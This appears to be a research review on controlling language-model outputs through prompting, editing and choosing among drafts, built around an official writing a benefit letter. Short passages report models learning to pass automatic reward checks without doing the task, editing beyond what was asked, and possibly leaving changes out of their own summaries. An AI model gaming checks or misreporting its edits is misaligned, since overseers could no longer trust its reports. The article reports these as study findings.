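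The main test used 64 source texts, including news articles, social media posts and passages from novels, with 32 goals for each. Each goal required changes to three of four attributes: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. A template turned the goals into requests such as "make this slightly more formal". The models tested included GPT-4.1 and members of the Llama 3, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families.

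GPT-4.1 had the lowest median steering error, 0.429, compared with 0.770 for choosing attribute levels at random. Larger models were better at changing a text by the right amount. In the Llama 3 family, median miscalibration fell from 0.667 with 8 billion parameters to 0.455 with 70 billion. Side effects hardly decreased with model size. Llama3.3-70B, the best model on this measure, still had a median orthogonality of 0.718, so its typical rewrite strayed from the requested change about as much as the one in the example.

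Some attributes tend to change together. When Chang and colleagues asked Llama3.3-70B for a harder text without mentioning formality, the text usually became more formal too. The model's median error was 0.404 when they asked it to change difficulty and formality in the same direction and 0.535 when they asked for opposite directions. This is a problem for the official, who wants a letter that is easy to read but still sounds official.

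Chang and colleagues tested whether better prompts would make Llama3.1-8B follow rewriting requests more closely. They tried several wordings, including more specific instructions, a request to explain the planned edits, and a warning not to change anything else. The best wording reduced median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444, but side effects stayed severe with all of them. Generating many rewrites and keeping the best one worked better but took a lot of computation.

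### What training fixed

Chang and colleagues then trained Llama3.1-8B by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for rewrites close to the goal. They simplified the task to two attributes, reading difficulty and formality, and asked the model to change only one of them. The table shows average results on texts the model had not seen in training.

| Llama3.1-8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
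|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Reward for low steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Reward for low miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Reward for few side effects only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

Training on the full steering error reduced that error by 60 percent and miscalibration by 70 percent, but side effects became slightly worse. The untrained model had few side effects partly because it changed the source text so little. It returned the text unchanged for 135 of 1,024 requests, which the trained model never did.

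Chang and colleagues also report that the trained model can control the two attributes more independently. Before training, orthogonality (lower is better) was 0.330 for requests that changed the attributes in opposite directions and 0.216 for requests that changed them in the same direction, a gap of 0.114. Training reduced the gap to 0.005, but mainly because the score for same-direction requests worsened to 0.322, while the score for opposite-direction requests improved only to 0.317.

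All of these results depend on simple formulas, which calculate reading difficulty from the length of words and sentences, and formality from the mix of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. Chang and colleagues chose these measures because anyone can check them and they always give the same result, but they don't measure meaning. The researchers removed rewrites that had nothing to do with the source, but a rewritten letter that left out the deadline would probably pass that check. They also assumed that every goal was achievable. Some combinations may not be, so part of the error may come from impossible goals rather than from the model.

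### Asking in words or changing the activations

Developers and researchers can also steer a model by shifting its internal activations. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, March 2026) compares this method with prompting, using its own test, SteerEval. The test defines each goal at three levels of detail. For example, level 1 might require an enthusiastic answer, level 2 enthusiasm expressed through celebratory emphasis, and level 3 the word "hooray".

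The researchers tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on goals involving personality, sentiment and language. Another model, GPT-4.1 mini, gave each answer three scores from 0 to 4, for meeting the goal, following the original instruction and reading fluently. They combined these scores with a harmonic mean, which is low if any score is low. The table gives the averages for Gemma-2-9B, calculated from the paper's detailed results. The paper's text gives slightly lower averages for activation steering.

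| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Prompt | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Prompt with three examples | 3.02 | 3.22 | 3.12 |
| Activation steering, DiffMean | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| Activation steering, RePS | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

DiffMean takes its direction from the difference between average activations with and without the desired property, while RePS learns a direction from pairs of good and bad answers. Both did as well as prompting at level 1, but at level 3 DiffMean almost never worked and RePS did much worse than prompting. This is not very surprising, because a general push towards enthusiasm does little to make the model write one particular word, whereas a prompt can contain the word.

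Xu and colleagues found that steering a model's activations more strongly usually made the target property clearer, but beyond a certain point the answers became less fluent and stopped following the instruction. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports similar damage. Steered answers scored 44.0 for relevance and 49.3 for coherence, while prompted answers scored about 80 and about 88.

SteerEval tested small models on one goal at a time, with no follow-up messages. Its results favor prompting for detailed requests, but they don't show how well a model does when an official has five requirements for the same letter.

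### Several instructions at once

Newer tests that combine requirements matter because leading models now score almost perfectly on IFEval, an older test with one to three simple instructions per request. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) tested 14 models on conversations in which a user states several requirements over four to ten turns. Some tasks used requirements that a program can check, such as a length range or a keyword at an exact position. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met every requirement in only 48.4 percent of these tasks. All of the tasks were solvable, because GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 had solved each one within eight attempts.

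On average, models passed 33.4 percent of tasks with one requirement, 20.5 percent with two and 12.5 percent with three. They were much better at following instructions about tone, audience or scope, and met 90.6 percent of these. But tasks with these instructions had about seven requirements each, and a model with a 90 percent chance of meeting each of seven independent requirements has a 48 percent chance of meeting them all (0.9⁷). The actual pass rates were somewhat higher, from 53.0 to 76.5 percent.

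An official will rarely need a keyword in the fourteenth position, so the 48.4 percent is weak evidence of how well a model would follow a request for an ordinary letter. The tests of tone and audience are closer to office work, but their results depend on which model does the grading. Changing the grading model moved a model's pass rate by about 7 points on average, although the ranking of the models stayed almost the same.

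It also seems to matter whether an instruction applies to one section or to the whole document. In *LIFT* (October 2026), Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues gave models a topic and an outline, with separate requirements for each section. GPT-5.5 scored 0.96 out of 1 on average, and Claude Fable 5 scored 0.88. When the requirements applied to the whole document and there was no outline, GPT-5.5 fell to 0.71 and Claude Fable 5 to 0.65, even though these tasks had far fewer requirements. Kimi K3 scored highest on the whole-document tasks, with 0.84.

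The small GPT-5 nano matched GPT-5.5 on whole-document requirements, with a score of 0.71, but was far behind on sections. The two models are unlikely to be equally good at following instructions, so the scoring may be partly responsible for the tie. A model judged the content requirements, and it agreed only moderately with human annotators (an F1 score of 0.73, where 1 is perfect). Still, the official probably has little to lose by writing "give the appeal deadline in the last paragraph" instead of "mention the appeal deadline".

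Developers also use automatic checks like these as rewards in training, and a model can learn to pass the checks without doing the task. Goldstein and colleagues found that this happened often with a common training set of simple format checks, and much less when most of the reward depended on whether each section had the right content.

For some instructions, the output does not show whether the model followed them. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) gives the example of telling a model to read each file individually. A model that skipped half the files might still produce an answer that looks good. If the official tells an agent to check the tenant's file before writing, the letter alone will not show whether it did so, and the official would need a record of the agent's actions.

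### Does a longer conversation help?

Most people start with a rough request and add details after seeing the reply. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested how this affects the result. They split 600 complete instructions into small pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. In one example, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. The user explains only later that Jay needs 60 snowballs, makes 20 an hour and loses 2 every 15 minutes.

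All 15 models tested, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the best at the time, did worse when an instruction was split across several messages than when they received it complete. Performance fell by an average of 39 percent. Splitting the instructions did not lose much information, since the models kept about 95 percent of their original performance when they received all the pieces together in one message. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, performance dropped even when the instruction was split across only two turns.

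The models mainly became less consistent. Laban and colleagues ran each task ten times and found that the score of a good run (the 90th percentile) fell by only 16 percent, but the gap between good and bad runs (the 90th and 10th percentiles) more than doubled. Models often gave a complete answer too early, guessed the missing details, and then relied on that answer even after the user had supplied the real ones.

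Newer models have the same problem. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (February 2026), Liu, Zhu and colleagues repeated four of the six tasks and revealed the details in a logical order. GPT-5.2's score fell from 92.7 percent (the paper's individual task scores average 91) to 48.5 percent. They attribute the drop to a mismatch between what users mean and what models understand. They argue that the simulated user is too passive and never corrects a wrong guess, and that no model, however large, can recover information the user has left out.

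Liu and colleagues are probably right that real users would object to some of the wrong guesses. Their argument about missing information is less convincing, because the user has normally provided every detail by the end of the conversation. Their own remedy also suggests that the information is there. They had a second model rewrite the conversation as one complete request, using general rules learned from earlier failures, and scores rose by 20 to 24 points. One of those rules was to take facts only from the user and ignore the model's earlier replies.

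Those replies do seem to cause some of the trouble. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (September 2026), Li, Li and colleagues gave five models the split instructions, and all of them still did worse than with complete instructions. On a scale from 0 to 1, their scores fell by between 0.137 (GPT-5.6 Luna) and 0.224 (Qwen3-14B). The researchers then replaced each model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged" and had it write the final answer again. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this fixed 51 percent of the failures but spoiled 15 percent of the successes. The average gain over all tasks was only 0.027, so deleting everything the model has said does not reliably solve the problem. Deleting the replies helped with choosing software commands but hurt with writing code, where earlier drafts are presumably more useful.

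The ComplexIF results seem to show the opposite, because models followed instructions equally well after four turns and after ten. But that test had no single-turn version for comparison, and a strong model had written the earlier replies in advance, so the tested models did not have to recover from their own bad guesses. They also followed early instructions as often as recent ones, which suggests that forgetting was not the main difficulty. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) likewise reports that models could often restate a constraint they had just broken. Much longer conversations may be different, since Xu and colleagues cite a study in which accuracy fell over 50 turns.

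Looking things up and reasoning for longer both help, but neither removes the problem. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports that access to documents improved answers, but models still did worse on average when a question arrived in pieces. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) reports that extra reasoning added 7 to 14 points on a test of long dialogues, but helped least when the model needed to wait before acting.

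Evidence from real conversations is scarcer. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used questions from real patients, and GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the first question to 59.0 on later ones. The follow-up questions may have been harder, so the result doesn't show how much of the drop came from the conversation itself.

An official who has received several bad drafts seems likely to get a better one by restating all the requirements in a new conversation than by restating them in the same one. GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1 to 76.6 percent when Laban and colleagues repeated every detail at the end of a conversation, and it scored 90.9 percent when they put the same details into a single message in a new conversation.

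## What control does editing give?

Editing means changing the output directly, either by hand or with an instruction tied to a chosen part of it. In principle, the rest stays the same. If only the date in the official's letter is wrong, the official can correct it and keep a good paragraph about the appeal. Restating every requirement in a new conversation would produce a new letter, which might lose that paragraph.

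### Why designers add editing to prompting

A prompt has to describe both the change and where to make it. *DirectGPT* (Masson, Malacria and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of replacing one word with a synonym. The user must say which word they mean, where it is, what to do with it, and that everything else should stay the same. Even then, the edit may have side effects. The chat format makes prompting harder because it encourages people to write as they would to a person, with long, polite requests that they can't easily reuse.

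*Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2023) argues that the difficulty starts before people write a prompt, because they may not know what the model can do for them, how to instruct it or what a good result would look like. The paper calls the gap between a first intention and a prompt that works the "gulf of envisioning".

The official may realize only on reading a draft that the letter should give the new monthly amount as well as the reduction. Spotting what is missing from a draft is often easier than foreseeing it. *Next Steps for Human-Centered Generative AI* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2023) therefore recommends letting users "talk back" to the system by editing an imperfect result. It also warns that too many controls overwhelm people. Both papers argue from theory and discussion among researchers, so they explain why editing might help but don't measure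 whether it does.

### Where the design recommendations come from

The best-known recommendations come from IBM. Weisz, He and colleagues (2024), in *Design Principles for Generative AI Applications*, set out six principles, each with four strategies. Two of the principles bear directly on editing:

- **Design for co-creation** includes a strategy called co-editing, in which both the user and the system can improve an output but the user keeps the authority to decide.
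- **Design for imperfection** asks designers to show where an output may be wrong and to provide ways of fixing it, such as editing tools, regeneration or alternative versions.

Weisz and colleagues distinguish flaws in the output, such as an invented fact, from mismatches between what the user wants, what the prompt says and what the model produces. Better models could eliminate the flaws, but Weisz and colleagues expect the mismatches to remain. If they are right, the official will still need to edit letters that contain no errors.

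The principles were developed in four rounds. A literature review produced seven principles and 22 strategies. Feedback from a research workshop and from IBM's designers led to a second version. In the third round, 18 design practitioners found 286 examples of the strategies in nine commercial products, including ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney. In the fourth, two product teams used the principles in their own design work.

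Co-editing was added to the list of strategies only in the third round, because the practitioners found examples of it that no existing strategy covered. In the same round, "Design for Human Control" became "Design for Co-Creation". Some practitioners had taken "controls" to include ordinary tools such as those in Photoshop, which Weisz and colleagues considered unrelated to the generative process. Yet their example of co-editing is Photoshop, where the user can work on the same image with both ordinary tools and the model. For a supervisor, the ordinary tools may be more important than the model, since they do exactly what the user makes them do.

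Subramonyam and colleagues reached a similar recommendation by a shorter route. They examined 12 systems, grouped features that did similar jobs and derived six design patterns:

1. Keep a visual record of prompts and outputs.
2. Suggest ideas for prompts.
3. Provide several outputs.
4. Make outputs explainable.
5. Use prompting strategies suited to the field.
6. Allow manual control of the output.

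The data tool Mirror follows the last pattern by letting users correct the database query a model has written. Subramonyam and colleagues don't claim their list is complete. Neither they nor Weisz and colleagues tested whether people who can edit get better results, so their recommendations mainly record what designers already do and find sensible.

### From rewriting by hand to editing a plan

The most direct way to edit is to rewrite the text by hand. The official deletes "1 May" and types "1 March" without using a model. This gives the official complete control over the wording, but they have to make every change themselves.

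In the next form, the official selects a sentence and tells the model what to do with it. The official controls where the change happens, and the model chooses the new words. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in language model, worked this way when Subramonyam and colleagues examined it in 2023.

With tracked changes, the model may propose edits anywhere in the letter, and the official accepts or rejects each one. The official has to read every edit, so this form of control takes much more work when the model rewrites ten sentences to fix one.

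The least direct form of editing is to edit an intermediate step. Software prompts the model to list the facts for the letter, the official corrects the list, and the model then writes the letter from it. Correcting the date in the list should correct it everywhere in the letter. But the model still writes the final text, so the official has to check that the letter gives the right date.

### How DirectGPT confines a change

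DirectGPT is an experimental interface that Masson and colleagues built on the model behind ChatGPT. It uses direct manipulation, the design approach behind the mouse and the desktop, in which people act on visible objects instead of describing them. The current text, code or drawing stays in a fixed place on the screen, and the user can work on it in four main ways.

In selection-based editing, the user highlights a passage and types a short instruction, such as "synonym". The software sends the model the whole text with a blank where the selected passage was, and asks it to rewrite only that passage. The software then puts the reply into the gap, so the model cannot change the surrounding text.

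The user can drag a word or shape into the prompt instead of describing it, as in "make this sound like *that*". For text, the software marks the dragged words with a unique label and puts that label in the prompt. This makes clear what the user means, but the model may change anything unless the user has also selected a passage.

**Reusable commands.** After each prompt, the software adds a button that applies the same instruction to something else. For example, the prompt "draw a line from here to there" becomes a tool that draws a line between any two points the user picks.

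One click on "Undo" reverses the last command, even if it changed five words at once. In an ordinary chat, the user has to ask the model to restore the earlier version. The failed attempt and the request both stay in the conversation, where they can affect later replies.

Masson and colleagues compared DirectGPT with a replica of ChatGPT that used the same model, gpt-3.5-turbo. Twelve people, all with experience of programming and ChatGPT, edited passages from novels, short pieces of code and simple drawings. Each person did 12 tasks with each interface. They had up to three minutes per task and rated how close they had come to the target.

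| Average result | ChatGPT replica | DirectGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Time per task | 1 min 57 s | 56 s |
| Tasks that reached the time limit | 35% | 8% |
| Prompts per task | 3.67 | 1.90 |
| Words per prompt | 20.0 | 5.8 |
| Closeness to target, from 1 to 5 | 3.89 | 4.84 |
| Usability score, out of 100 | 53 | 92 |

Selection seems to have mattered most. Participants tied 68 percent of their DirectGPT prompts to a selected part, and nine of the 12 named this feature as one of the most useful. Several said they couldn't easily tell whether each ChatGPT reply had changed anything else, and one called checking this "basically impossible".

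The benefit depended on the material. Ratings of closeness rose by 1.58 points for text and 1.17 for drawings, but by only 0.10 for code, which could easily be chance. Participants explained that it is easier to refer in words to a piece of code ("the first inner for loop") than to a word in the middle of a long paragraph. A letter is more like the novels than the code, so the official would probably benefit.

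The tasks favored DirectGPT because three out of four called for changes to particular parts, and participants always had a clear target. For changes to the whole text, participants returned to plain prompts. They also judged their own results. The model dates from 2023 and often misunderstood requests. When asked to remove the nose from a smiley face, it sometimes removed the eyes too. A current model would probably narrow the gap in speed, but a chat interface still couldn't guarantee that text outside the requested edit would stay the same.

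### Editing the steps before the final text

In *AI Chains*, Wu, Terry and Cai (2021) tested the least direct form of editing. A chain splits a task into steps, gives each step its own prompt and passes each result to the next step. In one task, the user had to turn blunt feedback on a presentation into a friendly review. The model first listed the problems the feedback mentioned, then suggested improvements for each, and finally combined everything into a paragraph. Users could edit the text at every step before the model continued.

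Twenty employees of a large software company either did this task or made French flashcards. Each used the chain and a plain text box, both running on Google's LaMDA model. On a seven-point scale, they rated their control at 6.2 with the chain and 4.5 with the text box. Two judges who didn't know which interface had produced which result preferred the chain's result 85 and 80 percent of the time.

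The chain also changed how people worked. On average, 51 percent of their actions with the text box were running the model again without changing anything, compared with 36 percent with the chain. When they did step in, they refined the model's text 77 percent of the time with the chain, compared with 41 percent with the text box, and were less likely to discard it and start over. Nine participants felt freer to make changes with the chain because a change to one part wouldn't disturb the others.

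These results don't show that editing made the reviews and flashcards better. Splitting a task into steps can improve a model's work even if nobody edits the intermediate text, and the study didn't test a chain without editing for comparison. Four participants were unsure how a change in the middle would affect the final result, and nine found the chain more complex and harder to learn.

### What editing costs

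Editing was faster than prompting in DirectGPT, but the chain did not save time. Participants took an average of 14.6 minutes with the chain and 12.4 with the text box. The difference was not statistically significant, but a study of only 20 people could easily miss a real two-minute slowdown.

Neither study had anyone write the text without a model, so neither shows whether correcting a draft is quicker than writing from scratch. That depends mostly on how long it takes to find the mistakes. Suppose the official can write and check the letter alone in eight minutes. If prompting takes one minute and checking the draft against the file takes three, using the model saves time only if correcting the draft takes less than four minutes.

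The evidence on quality is also incomplete. DirectGPT's participants said they came closer to the target, and the judges preferred the chain's results, but neither study counted factual errors. An official could produce a letter that reads better and still has the wrong date.

### Do models change only what the user asked them to change?

Many people leave the editing to the model, giving it a document and a list of changes. The model often returns the whole document and may change parts nobody asked it to touch. These unrequested changes are hard to measure in ordinary text because a bad sentence can be fixed in many acceptable ways. Code is easier to study because researchers can introduce an error themselves and so know the smallest repair.

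Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, did this with 400 short Python programs. Let C be the program with the error, G the smallest repair and M the model's repair. The function d counts the tokens that differ between two versions, as a share of the longer one. The excess editing is

E = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

If the smallest repair to a 100-token program changes one token and the model changes 20, the excess is 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.19. The leading models averaged an excess of 0.195 on repairs that worked. In one case, a single wrong line broke the program. GPT-5.4 removed five lines and added 60, and the result passed the same tests as the one-line repair.

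The excess varied widely between models. GPT-5.5, at a high reasoning setting, had an excess of 0.299, more than four times that of Claude Opus 4.7. Neither larger models nor longer reasoning reliably solved the problem. Asking the models to keep as much of the original code as possible helped more. In Zhu and colleagues' test, this reduced the average excess by a third, to 0.131, and raised the share of successful repairs by 2.3 percentage points. In Chang and colleagues' rewriting test, side effects remained severe despite a similar warning, but that test used a small model to change the style of whole texts.

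Zhu and colleagues had people examine 100 heavily edited repairs. The reviewers judged that about 82 percent of the clear cases contained unnecessary changes and that the rest were legitimate alternatives. Even a harmless change takes time, because someone has to read it to find out that it is harmless.

Models also seem to change more than they are asked to when they edit prose. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), which compares human and model revisions of the same essays, reports that GPT-5 mini changed the meaning more than the human writers did, even when the model was told to make minimal edits. The study measured this change as the distance between numerical representations of the texts, and that distance may partly reflect style. *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces* (2026) notes that models asked only to correct grammar routinely change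 the style as well.

### What happens over many edits?

Small changes could matter more in a document that a model edits repeatedly. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested 19 models on real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, recipes and music notation. They used pairs of edits in which the second reverses the first, so that two perfect edits restore the original content. In one pair, the model splits a ledger into a file for each type of expense and then, in a new session, merges the files back in date order.

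The researchers ran ten such pairs in a row, 20 edits in all, with nobody correcting mistakes along the way. A program for each field scored the result against the original. In a recipe, changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowered the score, but rewriting it as 0.2 kilograms did not. A score of 100 in the table means all the content survived. A severe failure is a drop of at least ten points in one pair of edits.

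| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a severe failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96% |

The three best models lost about a quarter of the content on average. Many pairs of edits went almost perfectly, and a few severe failures caused about 80 percent of the total damage, so checking the first few edits and then trusting the rest would be risky. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best ones more often kept it but introduced errors. A wrong figure is harder to notice than a missing paragraph.

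Laban and colleagues also gave four GPT models tools for reading and writing files and running code. With these tools, a model could change one line without copying out the whole document, but the models often rewrote whole files anyway. All four did worse with the tools than without them, and GPT-5.4's final score fell from 71.5 to 68.3. The researchers describe their setup as basic, so a well-designed commercial agent might do better.

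After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens but 59.9 on documents of about 10,000. Removing irrelevant files from the prompt raised its score in the main test from 71.5 to 77.8. Results also varied by field. Seventeen of the 19 models handled Python code without meaningful loss, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro met the study's standard for reliable work, a score of 98, in only 11 of the 52 fields.

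The test was harsher than most office work because its edits reorganized whole documents, which caused more damage than local edits did. Progress has also been fast. The versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 in the table are only 16 months apart, and newer models may well lose less. Still, the results are a good reason not to let a model maintain an important document for long without checking it.

### Which kind of edit suits the letter?

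The official's letter is about 150 tokens long, so a single edit by a good model will probably leave most of it intact. But a change to any of its few important facts could make the tenant lose money or the chance to appeal. If the date is wrong, the official should type the right one, because writing a prompt would take longer and the model could change the other facts.

The model is better used for rewording a clumsy sentence, which the official can select and ask it to put in plainer words. The software has to replace only that sentence, as DirectGPT does. If it just tells the model which sentence to change, the model can still alter the others. The official also needs to reread the new sentence, because the model may have changed the facts in it.

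Changing only one passage can make the letter inconsistent when other passages depend on it. Suppose the first paragraph says that the benefit will fall from 1 May, and the last says that the tenant will get the full amount until the end of April. If the official corrects only the first date, the two paragraphs will contradict each other. The official can fix both by hand, or correct a list of facts and have the model write the letter again. The second method makes more sense for a ten-page decision than for a short letter, but the model may change something else when it rewrites the text.

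If the whole letter sounds too harsh, the official has to let the model change all of it. It makes sense to ask the model to keep the facts and as much of the wording as possible, and then to use ordinary software to mark the differences from the previous draft. The model's own summary of its changes is less reliable because it may leave some out. For a template that the office revises every few months, staff should compare each new version with the last one a person approved, because a comparison with only the model's previous draft won't show mistakes already in that draft.

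## What control does choosing among several outputs give?

Selection means choosing among several of a model's outputs. It suits a supervisor who can recognize a good letter more easily than they can describe one. The official may see within seconds that a draft sounds cold, yet struggle to write an instruction that would make it warmer. Given three drafts, they only need to choose the one they prefer.

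Vafa and colleagues partly blame the same difficulty for the poor results of image prompts. To get around it, Chen and colleagues suggest a system for novices in visual design, who may not know the right terms. The system helps them decide roughly what they want, produces a set of candidates and then helps them narrow it down.

### How many drafts does it take?

If each draft is acceptable with probability p and the drafts are independent, the chance that n drafts include at least one acceptable one is

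1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

When p is 0.2, five drafts give 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent, and ten give 89 percent. Reaching 99 percent takes 21 drafts.

One reason these figures are too optimistic is that drafts of the same letter come from the same model, prompt and case file, so they often share errors. If the model misreads half of the office's files and never writes an acceptable letter for them, but each draft for the other half has a 0.4 probability of being acceptable, the average probability is still 0.2. However, five drafts will include an acceptable one only 46 percent of the time, and no number of drafts can raise this above 50 percent.

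The official can also choose badly. Say they read the drafts in order and send the first one that looks right. They approve 90 percent of the acceptable drafts they read, but also 10 percent of the unacceptable ones. If the drafts are independent, the share of approved letters that are acceptable is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 69 percent

so even an endless supply of drafts can't raise the official's success above 69 percent.

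The table gives the chance that the official sends a good letter, with the chance that they send a bad one in parentheses. In the remaining cases they reject every draft.

| | 1 draft | 5 drafts | 10 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent drafts, perfect chooser | 20% (0%) | 67% (0%) | 89% (0%) |
| Shared errors, perfect chooser | 20% (0%) | 46% (0%) | 50% (0%) |
| Independent drafts, fallible chooser | 18% (8%) | 54% (24%) | 66% (29%) |
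| Shared errors, fallible chooser | 18% (8%) | 40% (27%) | 43% (40%) |

In the last row, going from five drafts to ten raises the chance of a good letter by about 3 percentage points and the chance of a bad one by about 13. When the model has misread the file, each extra draft gives the official another opportunity to make a mistake.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) derives the same kind of ceiling for automatic checkers. It also allows for two other sources of shared error. Different models can have the same blind spots, and a checker that rechecks a draft tends to repeat its first verdict. Drafts from a second model, or a second check of the same draft, therefore help less than they would if the errors were independent.

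### Picking out the good draft

In mathematics, researchers know which answers are right, so they can measure the gap between producing a good answer and choosing it. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced the right answer at least once in 100 attempts for 82.9 percent of problems, and at least once in 10,000 attempts for 98.44 percent. But two common ways of choosing one answer, a majority vote and a scoring model, stopped improving after about 100 attempts. According to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, the accuracy of the majority vote stayed near 43 percent.

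*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) points out that a vote returns the model's most common answer, so it fails whenever that answer is wrong. In that case, more attempts only make it clearer which wrong answer is most common.

Newer models have the same difficulty with a more practical task, finding the right place to click on a screen. In *ScaleDiag* (2026), models that tried repeatedly gave both right and wrong answers in 23.1 percent of cases. In many of these cases, only one or two of eight attempts were right. Choosing the most central of the proposed points changed accuracy by between −1.4 and +0.3 percentage points, so it recovered almost none of the missed answers.

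All these programs choose using only the candidates. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) proves that extra candidates do not by themselves give a chooser more information about which one is right. An outside check can provide that information. The official has to open the case file to find out that the date should be 1 March, even if five drafts all give 1 May.

### Steering by picking images

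Vafa and colleagues tested selection with 500 people, who each tried to reproduce a goal image. Everyone began by writing a prompt for a first image. Some participants then revised their prompt, making up to five attempts in all. The others had to keep their first prompt. In each of four rounds, they saw two variations of their current image and either chose one or kept the image they had.

The image generator starts from a list of random numbers, z. To make a variation, the software mixed z with fresh random numbers ε:

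z′ = ((1 − s)z + sε) / √(s² + (1 − s)²)

A small s gives a variation close to the current image, and a large s gives a very different one. The divisor keeps the spread of the numbers the same.

The system used reinforcement learning to choose the size of the variations. Over 60,000 practice runs, a program simulated the user and always picked the image closest to the goal according to DreamSim, a model that estimates how similar two images look to people. The system tried ten values of s in each round, recorded how much closer to the goal the final image was than the first, and increasingly used the values that had worked best. With real users, the system made its suggestions without access to the goal image.

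The table shows how often the last image was closer to the goal than the first, with the average gain in DreamSim similarity in parentheses. The tile patterns were abstract designs that are especially hard to describe.

| Method | Ordinary images | Tile patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt | 54.7% (0.025) | 56.2% (0.029) |
| Choosing variations, without reinforcement learning | 62.0% (0.040) | 66.8% (0.053) |
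| Choosing variations, with reinforcement learning | 74.2% (0.053) | 70.7% (0.072) |

Selection with reinforcement learning clearly did better than rewriting the prompt. Whether the reinforcement learning itself helped is less certain, because the study was so small that chance could explain the 12-point difference on ordinary images.

The comparison also gave selection an advantage, because people who were choosing could keep an image they liked, while each new prompt replaced the previous image, sometimes with a worse one. The system had also trained on DreamSim, the same measure used to score the final images. An improved image was not necessarily a close match. The average gain on ordinary images was 0.053, on a scale where attempts in the paper's main study averaged about 0.65.

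The study used Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image generator that was already old when the paper appeared. Current generators follow prompts better, so rewriting a prompt is probably more effective now. The paper has no equivalent test for text, since participants in its main study could only write prompts. Selection may well help less with text, because reading three letters takes longer than glancing at three images.

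### What the best of 128 costs

Chang and colleagues tested selection by having Llama3.1-8B rewrite each text between 4 and 128 times. A program then kept the version with the lowest steering error (its distance from the goal).

The best of four rewrites by a small model had a median error of 0.404, slightly lower than the 0.429 that GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, achieved with one. Side effects were also slightly lower than those of the best model with a single rewrite. A small model can therefore produce good rewrites, but rarely does. Each doubling of the number of rewrites lowered the median error by at most 0.031, so the five doublings from 4 to 128 cannot have brought it below about 0.25.

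In the simpler test with two attributes, the best of 128 rewrites had an average error of 0.210. A single rewrite by the same model after reinforcement learning did better, at 0.119. For an organization that makes the same kind of request thousands of times, training the model may be more worthwhile than generating many drafts each time and keeping the best one.

The program measured every version against the exact goal. An official would need about an hour just to read 128 letters of 110 words each, and would probably miss some errors. These results are therefore roughly the best that selection could achieve with that model.

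### Choosing headlines

In *Harnessing the Power of LLMs*, Ding, Smith-Renner and colleagues (2023) compared selection with other kinds of control. They asked 40 people with experience in journalism, editing or writing to produce headlines for 20 news articles. Ten people wrote their own headlines. Another ten chose from three headlines by GPT-3.5. A third group first picked keywords for the model to emphasize and then chose from three headlines. The last group did the same but could also edit their chosen headline.

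Twenty experienced reviewers then ranked the headlines for each article from 1 (best) to 6 (worst), considering taste, attractiveness, clarity and truth. The headlines included the published one and one that GPT-3.5 had produced without human help.

| Method | Average rank | Minutes to create 20 headlines | Minutes including reading | Perceived control, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing by hand | 3.8 | 37 | 66 | 3.8 |
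| Selection | 3.7 | 11 | 56 | 3.4 |
| Keywords and selection | 3.4 | 14 | 47 | 3.9 |
| Keywords, selection and editing | 3.4 | 33 | 55 | 3.9 |
| GPT-3.5 alone | 3.2 | – | – | – |
| Published headline | 3.2 | – | – | – |

Choosing among several outputs was fast, but the chosen texts ranked no better than texts written by hand. Letting people pick keywords first improved the ranking and took only three more minutes. Editing the chosen texts afterward took another 19 minutes and did not improve the ranking.

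Editing may still have been worthwhile. One participant changed a headline that asked whether a lawn was "ruining the environment" to ask whether it was "contributing to climate change". The new wording is more careful but less striking, and the ranking combined truth with attractiveness, so it may not have reflected the gain in accuracy. Ding and colleagues did not count factual errors separately.

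Surprisingly, GPT-3.5 did better alone than with a person choosing among its headlines. The people choosing may have had different tastes from the reviewers. There were also only 20 headlines by GPT-3.5 alone, one per article, so a few that happened to be good could have changed the result.

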